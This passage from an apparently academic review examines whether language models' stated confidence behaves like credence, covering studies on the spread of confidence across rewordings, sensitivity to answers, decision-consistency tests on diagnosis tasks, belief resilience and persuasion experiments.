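These results can't be converted directly into a spread in confidence. A model may change its answer when its confidence in a claim falls from 0.51 to 0.49, but keep it when its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Some of the conflicts may also come from the few paraphrases that did change the meaning, since one faulty paraphrase is enough to create a conflict within a set. Still, the results make it likely that 0.014 is too low a figure for rewording in general. Nobody in these experiments reworded a question and measured confidence in one fixed answer to it.

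### Confidence that hardly moves

A reading can be steady because the model has a settled degree of confidence in its answer, or because the reading hardly depends on the answer at all. Xia and colleagues devised a measure called sensitivity to separate these possibilities. They kept to one instruction, sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, and grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated two averages from the largest and the smallest group:

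- the gap in confidence between an answer from the largest group and an answer from the smallest
- the gap in confidence between two answers within the largest group

Sensitivity is the size of the difference between these two averages, calculated for each question and then averaged over all questions. If every answer in the largest group got 0.90 and every answer in the smallest got 0.50, sensitivity would be 0.40.

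They also measured how much readings vary among answers with the same meaning, and simulated two artificial methods for comparison. The first used each question's difficulty but not the answer. The second returned 0 or 1 at random, with 1 more likely on easier questions.

| Method | Spread among equivalent answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.00–0.02 | 0.06 |
| P(True) | 0.03–0.06 | 0.23 |
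| Sequence likelihood | 0.06–0.08 | 0.18 |
| SAPLMA | 0.05–0.11 | 0.18 |
| P(IK) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulated: question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulated: random | 0.28 | 0.18 |

P(IK) scores zero because it is computed from the question before there is an answer. Stated confidence does not score much higher, even though the model can see its own answer when it states the number. Stated confidence also varies little with whether the answers are correct. Its sensitivity was 0.084 when the two groups were both right or both wrong, and 0.089 when one was right and the other wrong. For P(True), the corresponding values were 0.231 and 0.347.

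The artificial method that ignored the answer was almost perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy on average. It also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, because easy questions get more right answers. So neither good calibration nor steadiness shows that a number measures confidence in a particular answer.

Giving similar confidence to two different answers is sometimes reasonable. A model could reasonably give 0.4 to each of two rival answers, but not 0.9 to each. Yet the large Mistral model gave a confidence of 1.00 to three answers with different meanings when asked about a chess tournament. Similarly, Pawitan and Holmes found in 2024 that GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo put their confidence at 100 out of 100 for every answer in a set of 250 logic problems, although they got roughly a third of them wrong.

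High sensitivity doesn't prove that a method is good either. The random method scored 0.18, the same as sequence likelihood and SAPLMA, because its numbers changed all the time. Those two methods had a much smaller spread among equivalent answers. Confidence can also move in the wrong direction. When asked which type of lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model scored the highest possible sensitivity by stating a confidence of 1.00 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 in the right one, "Concave lens".

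Across all the models and methods, steadiness among equivalent answers and sensitivity to different ones had a rank correlation of −0.80. Confidence readings that varied little between answers with the same meaning also tended to vary little between answers with different meanings. Stated confidence fits this pattern, so its low spread is weak evidence that a model has a settled credence in each answer.

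### Two newer models

GPT-4o and the open models in that experiment are no longer among the strongest. Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, ran a small check on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 100 factual questions under two versions of the confidence request. One asked it to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other to accompany its answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, and slightly less for both when they could search the web.

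These correlations are higher than the 0.66 between people's repeated estimates, which suggests that the models ranked the questions by confidence fairly consistently. But a correlation, like the consistency ICC, does not reflect a shift that affects every reading equally, and it also depends on how much the questions differ. The two requests were also worded similarly. Each model gave its answer and its confidence together, so some pairs of scores may concern different answers.

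An absolute-agreement ICC would deal with the first problem, but none of these studies reports an ICC for confidence across wordings. Converting the average spreads from Xia and colleagues into an ICC would require knowing how widely a model's confidence varies between questions. With a spread of 0.087, the ICC would be 0.92 if the true scores were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, but 0.31 if they were evenly spaced from 0.8 to 1. Models that give most of their answers high confidence would be closer to the second case.

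### Shared components in a small model

If a model has one internal degree of confidence that different wordings distort, the same parts of the network should produce its stated confidence under each wording. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The model answered questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one. They kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones, and estimated how much each component of the network contributed to the reduction.

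They repeated the analysis with three other confidence questions, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?" Of the ten most important components under the original question, eight were also in the top ten under one new question, seven under another and six under the third. The model has 612 components of the kinds they ranked, so two random lists of ten would usually have none in common. The effect of replacing the answer varied much more in strength. It lowered the preference for high numbers by 10.6 under one wording and by 3.4 under another, measured in the network's raw scores.

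This gives some support to the view of credence as an inner state reported with error, because a largely shared mechanism seems to operate at different strengths under different wordings. But a second test by Zhao and colleagues, in which they replaced the model's answer with other answers, is less encouraging. When the question was about Henry Feilden's occupation and the model had said "architect", the replacements included "politician" (the correct answer), "priest" and "board game". On average, a plausible wrong answer reduced the preference for high numbers by 7.7, the correct answer by 8.5 and an unrelated phrase by 8.7. A model that believes its own answer can reasonably lose confidence when it sees any other. But a model with credences about Feilden's occupation should be much more confident in "priest" than in "board game", and the small difference between the averages suggests that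 these components barely distinguish plausible answers from unrelated phrases.

### Repeating the same prompt

The spread from resampling is harder to find in the published figures than the spread from rewording. It is very small at a temperature of zero, where Pawitan and Holmes found that about 1% of answers differed between runs.

Xia and colleagues report how much confidence varied among sampled answers with the same meaning, which is the closest thing to a resampling test at a higher temperature. For stated confidence, the spread was at most 0.02. However, the answers could differ in wording, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of chance. For the question about the lens, SAPLMA gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave", probably because the two answers end in different tokens.

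A cleaner test is to fix the claim and the prompt and ask for a probability many times. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* did this in 2024 and found that models' repeated judgements vary most in the middle of the scale, as people's often do. A spread of 0.01 or 0.02 is therefore unsurprising in a model that nearly always states a confidence close to 1.

None of the 2026 experiments on confidence repeatedly measures one stated probability in this way, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. Yagubyan's repeated quality scores from two OpenAI models are a rough substitute. Their standard error was 0.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores rate the quality of answers, not the probability of a claim.

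### A fixed maximum spread

The simplest tolerance is a single limit for every claim. Xia and colleagues call a method robust if its readings for the same answer differ by no more than ε between any two equivalent prompts. They don't propose a value for ε, but they prove that the standard deviation of such readings is at most ε/2. It reaches that maximum when half the readings are at one end of the range and half at the other. For example, if no two readings may differ by more than 0.20, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.10.

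A small spread doesn't rule out a large gap between the highest and lowest readings. With ten readings, a spread of 0.10, measured as a standard deviation, allows a gap of about 0.45 if one reading is high, one is low and the other eight are in the middle. Average spreads are even weaker evidence about a particular claim. If the average is 0.014, up to 14% of cases can have a spread above 0.10, and if it is 0.087, up to 87% can.

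Unlike reliability, a fixed limit doesn't depend on what else the researcher asked. If the limit is 0.10, the lower end of the human range, stated confidence is within it on average in every test except the reworded confidence question on PopQA, while SAPLMA exceeds it on three of the four question sets. If the limit is 0.05, stated confidence exceeds it on all four sets when the confidence question is reworded. The lake readings, with a spread of 0.15, exceed both limits but would be within a limit of 0.20, the upper end of the human range.

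A method can also satisfy any limit on spread by compressing its scores into a narrower range. Platt scaling, for example, puts sequence likelihood through a fixed curve. This adds no information, and the two methods separate right answers from wrong ones equally well on all four sets, but the average spread falls from about 0.05 to 0.01. This fivefold drop comes only from the change of scale, so a smaller spread alone does not show that the model's confidence has become steadier.

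Sensitivity shrinks along with the spread, from 0.18 to 0.04, so dividing the spread by the sensitivity largely removes the effect. The ratio is roughly 0.3 for both methods. For stated confidence, it is about 0.25 when the answer instruction varies (0.014 / 0.057) and about 1.5 when the confidence question varies (0.087 / 0.057). These ratios are imperfect comparisons because the spread is a standard deviation and the sensitivity is an average gap. But if the readings follow a bell curve, the wording of the confidence question matters more than which answer the model is rating. A spread of 0.087 would then mean that two versions of the question give numbers about 0.10 apart on average, whereas switching to an answer with a different meaning adds only about 0.06.

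A ratio that high is a serious obstacle to attributing a credence in a particular answer, even when the spread is within the human range. It is less of an obstacle to saying that a model is more confident on some questions than on others, because sensitivity compares only rival answers to the same question. Attributing a credence therefore requires both a limit on spread and readings that differ between claims by more than rewording alone would produce.

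## Whether unstable confidence still predicts a model's choices

Limiting the spread of a model's confidence readings and checking that they differ between claims both compare the readings only with each other. Together with an agent's desires, a credence should also explain the agent's choices. On accounts that tie credence to action, a confidence reading that helps explain a model's choices in this way is a good candidate for a credence, even if it varies somewhat when researchers repeat the question. The reading need not be accurate. A doctor who wrongly gives a disease a probability of 0.9 and treats the patient accordingly still has a credence of 0.9.

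### Two conditions that link a number to choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this idea in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models short descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model whether it could make a decision and what it would choose if it had to. They recorded the result as "ill", "not ill" or "defer".

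The test makes no assumption about whether a model minds missed illnesses more than false alarms. It allows any utilities, provided that they depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model simply likes whatever it happened to do. If p is the stated probability of illness, and u(a,1) and u(a,0) are the utilities of action a for an ill and a healthy patient, the action's expected utility is

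U_a(p) = p × u(a,1) + (1 − p) × u(a,0).

A strict maximiser always takes the action with the highest U_a. Yamin and colleagues also allow random choice. Their agent gives each action a probability q_a, and picks these probabilities to maximise

Σ_a q_a U_a(p) − C(q),

where C is a convex penalty that can make it worthwhile to mix actions. With one such penalty, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(U_a), which is a standard model of choice in economics.

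If an agent like this holds p as its credence, its behaviour must satisfy two conditions. One is conditional independence: once we know p, the action must tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. In symbols, with θ = 1 for an ill patient and A for the action,

A ⊥ θ | p, which means P(θ = 1 | A, p) = P(θ = 1 | p).

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.4 probability of being ill and diagnoses illness in half of them. If those 100 turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's choices drew on information that wasn't reflected in its stated probability.

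The other condition is monotonicity. As p rises, choices must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. If d_a = u(a,1) − u(a,0), then whenever p < p′,

Σ_a q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ_a q_a(p′) d_a.

Researchers can check this without knowing the utilities. They search for values d_a, not all equal, that make the inequality hold throughout, and the condition fails only if no such values exist.

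Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some agent with the stated probabilities as its credences would produce the same pattern of numbers, choices and outcomes, and that if either condition fails, no agent with those credences could, whatever its utilities.

Yamin and colleagues compare passing the test to failing to refute the model's report, which is weaker than confirming it. A model that deferred on every patient would pass regardless of the numbers it stated, because its choices would never vary and so could never change in the wrong direction. The test is therefore informative only when a model chooses differently for different patients.

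### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Two of the tasks used real records, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two used probability networks built by a pediatrics expert, one for fever and one for crying infants. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

Conditional independence failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers trained a program to predict illness from the model's stated probability alone, and then from the stated probability and the model's action together. If the stated probability contained all the model's information about the illness, adding the action would not improve the predictions.

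| Model | Reduction in squared error from adding the action (95% interval) | Spread over repeats | Typical gap between two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. Wilder, one of the team, concludes that it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs for tasks like these. The averages support his conclusion, but the results differed widely between tasks. On the fever task, adding the action reduced the error by less than 2% for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek. On the heart disease task, it reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning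 and 22% for DeepSeek. A model's number can therefore summarize its information almost completely on one subject and poorly on another.

Monotonicity held up better. Nine combinations clearly satisfied it and six were borderline, including all four for diabetes. Only Llama on fever violated it, by a small margin.

Overconfidence doesn't explain the failures of conditional independence, which remained when the researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to match the actual rates of illness. Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence in Lindley and colleagues' sense by comparing direct probabilities with values calculated from related answers. No model was consistently best, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

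The last two columns of the table measure instability. The repeats give a resampling spread of about 0.1, at the lower end of the human range. The second wording told the model that the researchers would score its estimate by squared error, which is not evidence about the patient. Two readings with independent errors of 0.10 would typically differ by 0.14, so Llama's gap of 0.22 shows that the wording changed its estimates. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the gap is smaller than independent errors of 0.09 would produce, so the reported spread may be somewhat too high.

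### What noise does to the test

The two conditions assume that researchers know the model's credence, but a stated number may be only a noisy reading of it. For example, a hypothetical model has a perfectly calibrated credence in illness of 0.6 for half its patients and 0.8 for the rest, and it diagnoses illness only in the 0.8 group. Its stated probability is 0.1 too low half the time and 0.1 too high the other half.

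Patients with a reading of 0.7 then come equally from the two halves, and 70% of them are ill. Of those the model diagnosed, 80% are ill, compared with 60% of those it didn't. Conditional independence fails because the action, unlike the reading, shows which credence the model had. This happens even though the model acts perfectly on a real credence. Adding the action to the reading would reduce the squared error by 2.4%.

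A model can therefore fail the test and still have a credence, but noise can explain only a small failure. Suppose that calibrated credences are distributed evenly from 0 to 1, errors follow a bell curve, and the model diagnoses illness whenever its credence exceeds 0.5. Adding the action then reduces the error by about 1% if the bell curve has a spread of 0.10, and by about 0.1% if the spread is 0.05. Adding a second threshold, so that the model can also defer, roughly doubles these reductions.

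The true probabilities in the heart disease cases ranged over the whole scale, and the spread for GPT-5 and DeepSeek was between 0.06 and 0.08. On these assumptions, noise would account for a reduction of about 1% or less, while Yamin and colleagues found a reduction of 10% to 22%. Noise could explain more of the reduction if the models' credences fell within a narrow range.

The pattern across tasks also counts against noise as the main cause. If it were, combinations with a larger spread should tend to fail by more. But the correlation between spread and size of failure over the 16 combinations is about −0.28, and close to zero without Llama on diabetes. That combination had the smallest spread, 0.04, and the largest failure, a reduction of about 30%. However, its readings typically differed by 0.25 between the two wordings. Repeating a single wording can't reveal errors that the wording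 causes, and if those errors differ from patient to patient, they hide information just as random noise does.

Noise in the readings usually preserves monotonicity, because higher readings still come from higher credences on average. A noisy reading of a real credence should therefore fail the first condition and pass the second, which fits 15 of the 16 combinations. But any number that leaves out part of a model's information also produces this pattern, so the pattern doesn't distinguish such a number from a noisy reading of a credence.

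Averaging can separate the two explanations. If the spread is 0.10, the mean of five independent readings has an error of about 0.045. In the example with evenly spread credences, the reduction from adding the action would then fall from 1% to about 0.1%. If averaging real readings hardly lowered the reduction, random noise could not be its main source.

### How much spread a decision can bear

For a single choice, noise matters only if it can carry a reading across the point at which the choice changes. If a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed illness costs c_FN, diagnosing illness is the better choice when the credence exceeds

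t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

With costs of 7 and 3, the threshold is 0.70. Suppose a model acts on whatever reading it has at the time, and its readings follow a bell curve with mean m and spread s. The chance that a reading falls on the wrong side of the threshold is

Φ(−|m − t| / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a spread of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.70, a mean of 0.72 falls on the wrong side about 34% of the time, and a mean of 0.85 about 0.1% of the time.

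The tolerable spread therefore depends on the decision. If we accept a reading on the wrong side of t at most 5% of the time, the spread can be no larger than |m − t| / 1.64. This limit is 0.012 for the mean of 0.72 and 0.091 for the mean of 0.85, so a spread of 0.05 is about four times the limit in the first case but within it in the second.

Whether the lake readings, with their mean of 0.75 and spread of 0.15, are steady enough depends on the choice.

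| Threshold for acting | Readings on the wrong side | Largest spread that keeps this to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 37% | 0.03 |

Frequent reversals near a threshold are less harmful than they look, because the two choices are then almost equally good. The expected loss from noise is the chance that a reading falls on the wrong side of the threshold, times the distance |m − t| between the mean and the threshold, times the combined loss from one mistake of each kind. It never exceeds 0.17 × s times that combined loss, which is less than 1% of it when the spread s is 0.05.

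The reversals make individual choices hard to predict from the credence. But a credence of 0.72 with a spread of 0.05 still implies that the model should diagnose illness in about 66% of repeated runs. Researchers could test this by repeating the decision as well as the probability question. If the decisions split in that proportion, the fluctuation affects whatever guides the model's choices. If the model makes the same decision every time while its stated probability keeps crossing the threshold, its credence is steadier than its reports.

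This test shows when a credence, if we attribute one to a model, is precise enough to explain a particular choice. It can't settle by itself whether the model has a credence, since it would be odd for that to depend on which choice the model is offered.

### Acting on a number already in the prompt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) report a much closer link between confidence and choice. They offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each worth a $1 gain for correct code and a $1 loss for incorrect code. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract as a percentage, then accepted or declined it. They selected tasks so that each model could solve half of them, but every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

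The models' decisions nevertheless followed their predictions. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the prediction cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and nearly all decisions fell on the correct side of it. The cut-offs also implied that every model was averse to risk. Overconfidence therefore led to poor decisions, though they were reasonable given the models' own predictions.

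Part of this consistency may come from the method. A model that accepted 95% of contracts would match a cut-off of zero at least 95% of the time, whatever its predictions. More seriously, the model wrote its prediction and its decision on the same line, with the prediction first. A model that had just written "90%" could accept the contract simply to keep its text consistent, without having any degree of confidence that lasted beyond that line. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that reported confidence may differ from a "true confidence" that guides decisions, but they take the close fit as evidence that the reports are reliable.

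Another experiment shows how much difference it makes to include a probability in the decision prompt. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same four diagnosis tasks and the same models. They estimated the relative penalties each model seemed to assign to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, based on its stated probabilities and separate decisions. They then counted how often the model's decision was the best one given those penalties and probabilities. They repeated the process with either the model's own earlier number or the true probability in the decision prompt.

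| Model | No number in the prompt | Model's own number | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5's decisions were always consistent with its own stated probability when the prompt included that number, but only three-quarters of the time when it didn't. Its decisions were almost as consistent with the true probability when the prompt included that instead, even though that number didn't come from the model. Acting in line with a number in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the number is the model's own credence.

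Supplying a probability also changed how much weight the models gave to different outcomes, making them act as if deferring were worse. Predictions of the benefit of supplying true probabilities correlated at −0.26 with the actual benefit when they used the original estimates of these weights, and at 0.75 when they used re-estimated weights.

The objection that a model may be only locally consistent is therefore serious for the contract experiment. It is much weaker against the tests that collected numbers and decisions in separate conversations, and the first column of the table is the fairer measure of how well a stated probability predicts a choice. Even that column slightly overstates the predictive power, because in some tasks the models almost always deferred, and any rule that favoured deferral would have matched their choices.

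Adding random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every probability changed the median estimated cost ratios by at most about 2.5%. This is a mild check, since it raises an existing spread of 0.10 only to 0.11. Averaging five readings is a better check because it should cut the random error by more than half, and it changed the ratios by less than 2%. But the researchers estimated these ratios from many patients at once, so individual errors largely cancelled out. A spread that barely affects estimates of a model's general trade-offs can still be too large to let us predict its decision about one patient.

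### Using choices to decide between wordings

The revealed-preference study also bears on Keeling and Street's objection that any choice of prompt is arbitrary. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probabilities again with a prompt that stated the penalty for each mistake. The penalties are not evidence about the patient, but the new probabilities typically differed from the original ones by between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model. The researchers then checked which set of probabilities better explained decisions the models had made when told the penalties. The probabilities from the original prompt did better for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek, while those from the second prompt did slightly better for Llama.

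If one wording yields confidence numbers that account for a model's choices better than another wording's do, we have a reason other than convenience to prefer it. That reason applies only to the choices tested, and the result for Llama suggests that no wording will be best for every model.

A model's choices can also be predictable when it explains them poorly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The researchers estimated the weight of each attribute from a model's choices on 400 problems and used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when the models named the attribute that had mattered most, their answers matched the estimated weights only 61% of the time. The pattern persisted when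 the researchers changed the order of the prompt and resampled the answers. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the estimated weights.

These weights measure priorities rather than probabilities, so they are not direct evidence of credences. But they do show that a model can have a fairly steady basis for its choices even when its reports are unreliable. For the lake, researchers could offer a model bets at many prices, under each of the three wordings and in separate conversations, without asking for a probability. If the model switched from buying to refusing at a price of about 0.75 under every wording, its choices would be better evidence of its credence than stated probabilities that ranged from 0.60 to 0.90.

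## Whether confidence survives added information

If a model bet on the lake at about 0.75 under every wording, its credence would be stable under irrelevant changes. But a credence ought to change when its holder gets relevant evidence, and how much it ought to change depends on more than its current value. Two people can have the same credence and respond very differently to the same news. Philosophers call a credence resilient to the extent that it stays the same when its holder takes further information into account.

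Suppose two people both have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss of a coin will land heads. One knows that the coin is fair. The other knows nothing about it and treats every possible bias, from never landing heads to always landing heads, as equally likely. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The first person's credence in heads on the next toss is still 0.5. The second person's credence after h heads in n tosses is, by the laws of probability, (h + 1) / (n + 2), so it rises to 11/12, or about 0.92.

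Brian Skyrms introduced resilience in the 1970s to explain what is special about objective chances. His measure is 1 minus the largest change in a credence that any information in a chosen set could produce. If the set covers the results of ten tosses, the first person's credence has a resilience of 1 and the second person's has a resilience of about 0.58. The philosopher James Joyce later used the idea to distinguish the balance of the evidence, which determines how high a credence should be, from its weight, which is roughly how much evidence there is. A credence based on weightier evidence tends to move less afterwards. For example, someone who started from ignorance but has since watched 100 tosses, half of them heads, also has a credence of 0.5, but ten more heads would raise it only to 61/112, or about 0.54.

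None of this sets a limit on spread. An irrelevant prompt change should not move a coherent credence at all, whether its resilience is high or low. The person who goes from 0.5 to 0.92 is not unstable either, since her starting point requires that change.

Sensitivity to wording and sensitivity to evidence may still be connected in practice. If a model treats a change in wording as slight evidence, its credence will shift most where it rests on little evidence. A cue that the model treats as one more head would move the uninformed credence from 0.50 to 0.67, but the credence based on 100 tosses only to 0.505. On this hypothesis, a large spread across rewordings would indicate that the model has little evidence for its credence, and genuine evidence should move the model furthest on the claims with the largest spread.

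### Leitgeb's condition on outright belief

Hannes Leitgeb built a theory of outright belief on a similar idea. The threshold view requires a high enough credence for belief, and Leitgeb adds that the credence must stay high under new information. With a threshold of 1/2, a proposition X is stable if its probability stays above 1/2 given any proposition that is consistent with X and has a probability above zero.

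Suppose there are three possible worlds, and X is true only in the first two. The worlds could have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, or of 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25. X has a probability of 0.75 in both cases.

| Information received | Probability of X, first case | Probability of X, second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The actual world is the first or third | 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.90 = 0.72 |
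| The actual world is the second or third | 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29 |

Any other information consistent with X either leaves its probability at 0.75 or raises it to 1. The lowest value is therefore 0.58 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, so X is stable only in the first. A quicker check works for this threshold, because X is stable when each world where it is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false combined. The first case passes because 0.35 is greater than 0.25, while the second fails because one of the worlds where X is true has a probability of only 0.10.

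In Leitgeb's theory, the strongest proposition that a rational person believes must be stable, and she also believes whatever follows from it. In the second case, she could believe X only because she believed the stronger proposition that the first world is actual. The theory also deals with the lottery. If someone holding one of a hundred tickets learns that the winner is either her ticket or one particular other ticket, her credence that hers will lose falls from 0.99 to 0.5. That is not above the threshold, so the proposition that her ticket will lose is not stable.

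This is a condition on outright belief, and it takes the person's credences as given, so it doesn't determine how much her readings may vary before we should stop crediting her with those credences. But spread in the readings can change a verdict about belief. Suppose a researcher measures the probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 separately, each with a spread of 0.15 like that of the lake readings. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the two measurements are in the wrong order about a third of the time, and X then looks unstable. With a spread of 0.05, this happens about 8% of the time.

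### Grading the stability of a model's beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, adapted Leitgeb's condition into a score. His test is all or nothing, so one damaging piece of information counts as much as a thousand. Their score for a believed statement P is the share of other statements that leave the belief standing:

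γ(P) = (number of statements x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

The statements x are all those the model does not disbelieve, except P, and t is a threshold for belief. If 176 of 200 such statements leave the probability of P above t, then γ(P) = 0.88.

The researchers estimated the probabilities with probes. For each of twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they trained a probe to sort statements into "true", "false" and "neither". The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", on which a model ought to suspend judgement. The researchers counted the statements a probe classed as true as the model's beliefs, and t was the lowest probability of "true" among them. Because there are three classes, t can be as low as about 1/3. To estimate Pr(P | x), they gave the model a sentence of the form "Given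 x, P" and applied another probe trained on sentences of that form.

The researchers tested statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. They averaged each model's stability scores and then took the median over models, which was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. The probability of a statement on its own predicted part of its stability, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for on new cases) between 0.39 and 0.47. The remaining variation, more than half of the total, was not all noise. When the researchers compared it between pairs of models, 99% of the correlations were positive, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31. Some statements therefore tend to be fragile in many models, though the models shared test statements and a probing method, which could produce some of the agreement.

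The researchers then tested whether the stability scores were related to the model's behaviour. They paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true or false, and challenged its answer three times as a disagreeing user might. After each challenge, they recorded how far the probability of the original answer had moved in either direction. It moved more on average for the less stable statements in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 per challenge. Their 95% confidence intervals included zero in 24 combinations, were entirely positive in 11, and were entirely negative in one.

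The score is an odd measure of resilience because most of the statements in the test are unrelated to each other. Learning where Surat is gives no information about Oslo, so for most pairs Pr(P | x) ought to equal Pr(P). A score below 1 then shows mainly that unrelated text changes the reading. This makes the score closer to a measure of sensitivity to irrelevant prompt changes than a measure of resilience. The test also contains no disjunctions like "the second or third", which was the damaging information in the three-world example.

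The estimate of Pr(P | x) also falls when x might be false, even if x is unrelated to P. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" has the same truth value as P when x is true or neither true nor false, but is itself neither when x is false. Suppose P has a 0.60 chance of being true and a 0.40 chance of being false, and an unrelated x has a 0.30 chance of being false. The conditional then has a 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 chance of being true, although the ordinary conditional probability is still 0.60. With a threshold of 0.45, the belief would not survive this irrelevant information. The researchers deliberately kept this feature so that doubt of the "neither" kind could count against a belief. When they used a second method that rescales to remove it, scores clustered near 1.

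They therefore warn that the score's absolute values depend on the estimator and the probe, and they put more trust in its ranking of statements, which was similar under both methods in every setting. One alternative probe broadly reproduced the findings, and a second, simpler one reproduced them less well. They describe the probe's outputs as estimates of support, not direct observations of a single underlying credence. So 0.88 is not a threshold a model must reach before we can attribute beliefs to it.

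### Text that is no evidence at all

In an earlier experiment, added text of little or no relevance had a much larger effect. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 100 statements and then asked whether another statement was true, false or neither. The 100 statements came either from fiction, like "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", or from a program that invents names. The researchers counted how many of the true statements that a model had accepted without the extra text it no longer called true.

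| Statements placed before the question | True city statements given up | True definitions given up |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| From fiction, accurate or not | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and accurate to the story | 17% | 29% |

These figures are medians over the models. A hundred sentences about places like Norminsk are no evidence that Surat is outside India, so a model that updated only on evidence would have given up almost nothing. A possible defence is that a long run of nonsense may lead a model to suppose that the conversation is about an invented world. It would then be answering a different question, and its credence about the real world could be unchanged. But in that case its answer depends on guesses about the setting that the person asking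 may know nothing about.

In the same study, the researchers also relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probes. The retrained probes reclassified fewer than 8% of true statements as untrue on any subject. Unlike the test in which the models' answers wavered, this one left the activations unchanged, because the model still read each test statement alone. The low rate therefore shows that the probe's boundary between true and untrue barely moves under relabelling, but it doesn't establish whether a model's internal confidence survives reading a hundred invented sentences.

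Role instructions, such as telling a model to be a tax accountant, are another kind of text that carries no information about the world. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models two questionnaires about general beliefs, such as whether the world is a safe place. The answers shifted when a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) gave the model an identity or a contemplative outlook, and again after dialogues of 60 messages. If credences belong to personas, however, the instruction may have replaced one persona with another, and the two sets of answers would then come from different subjects.

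### Testimony and persuasion

When a user disagrees with a model, the disagreement is some evidence, since people are right about many things, and how much it should count depends on who is speaking and how sure they are. *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It* (2026) paired different ways of expressing a belief with facts about the world and tested 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Some expressions persuaded models more consistently than others, and larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less inclined to go along with the user. "I have checked this" should change a listener's confidence more than "I have a hunch", so only differences between equally strong expressions would count as instability.

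Persuasion experiments raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), six models answered yes-or-no questions and then received up to four rounds of false messages written by GPT-4o, which used repetition, logical argument, claims to credibility or emotional appeal. After each round, the researchers asked the question again separately and read the answer from the token probabilities. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model was not talked out of a correct answer, averaged over the four methods of persuasion.

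| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
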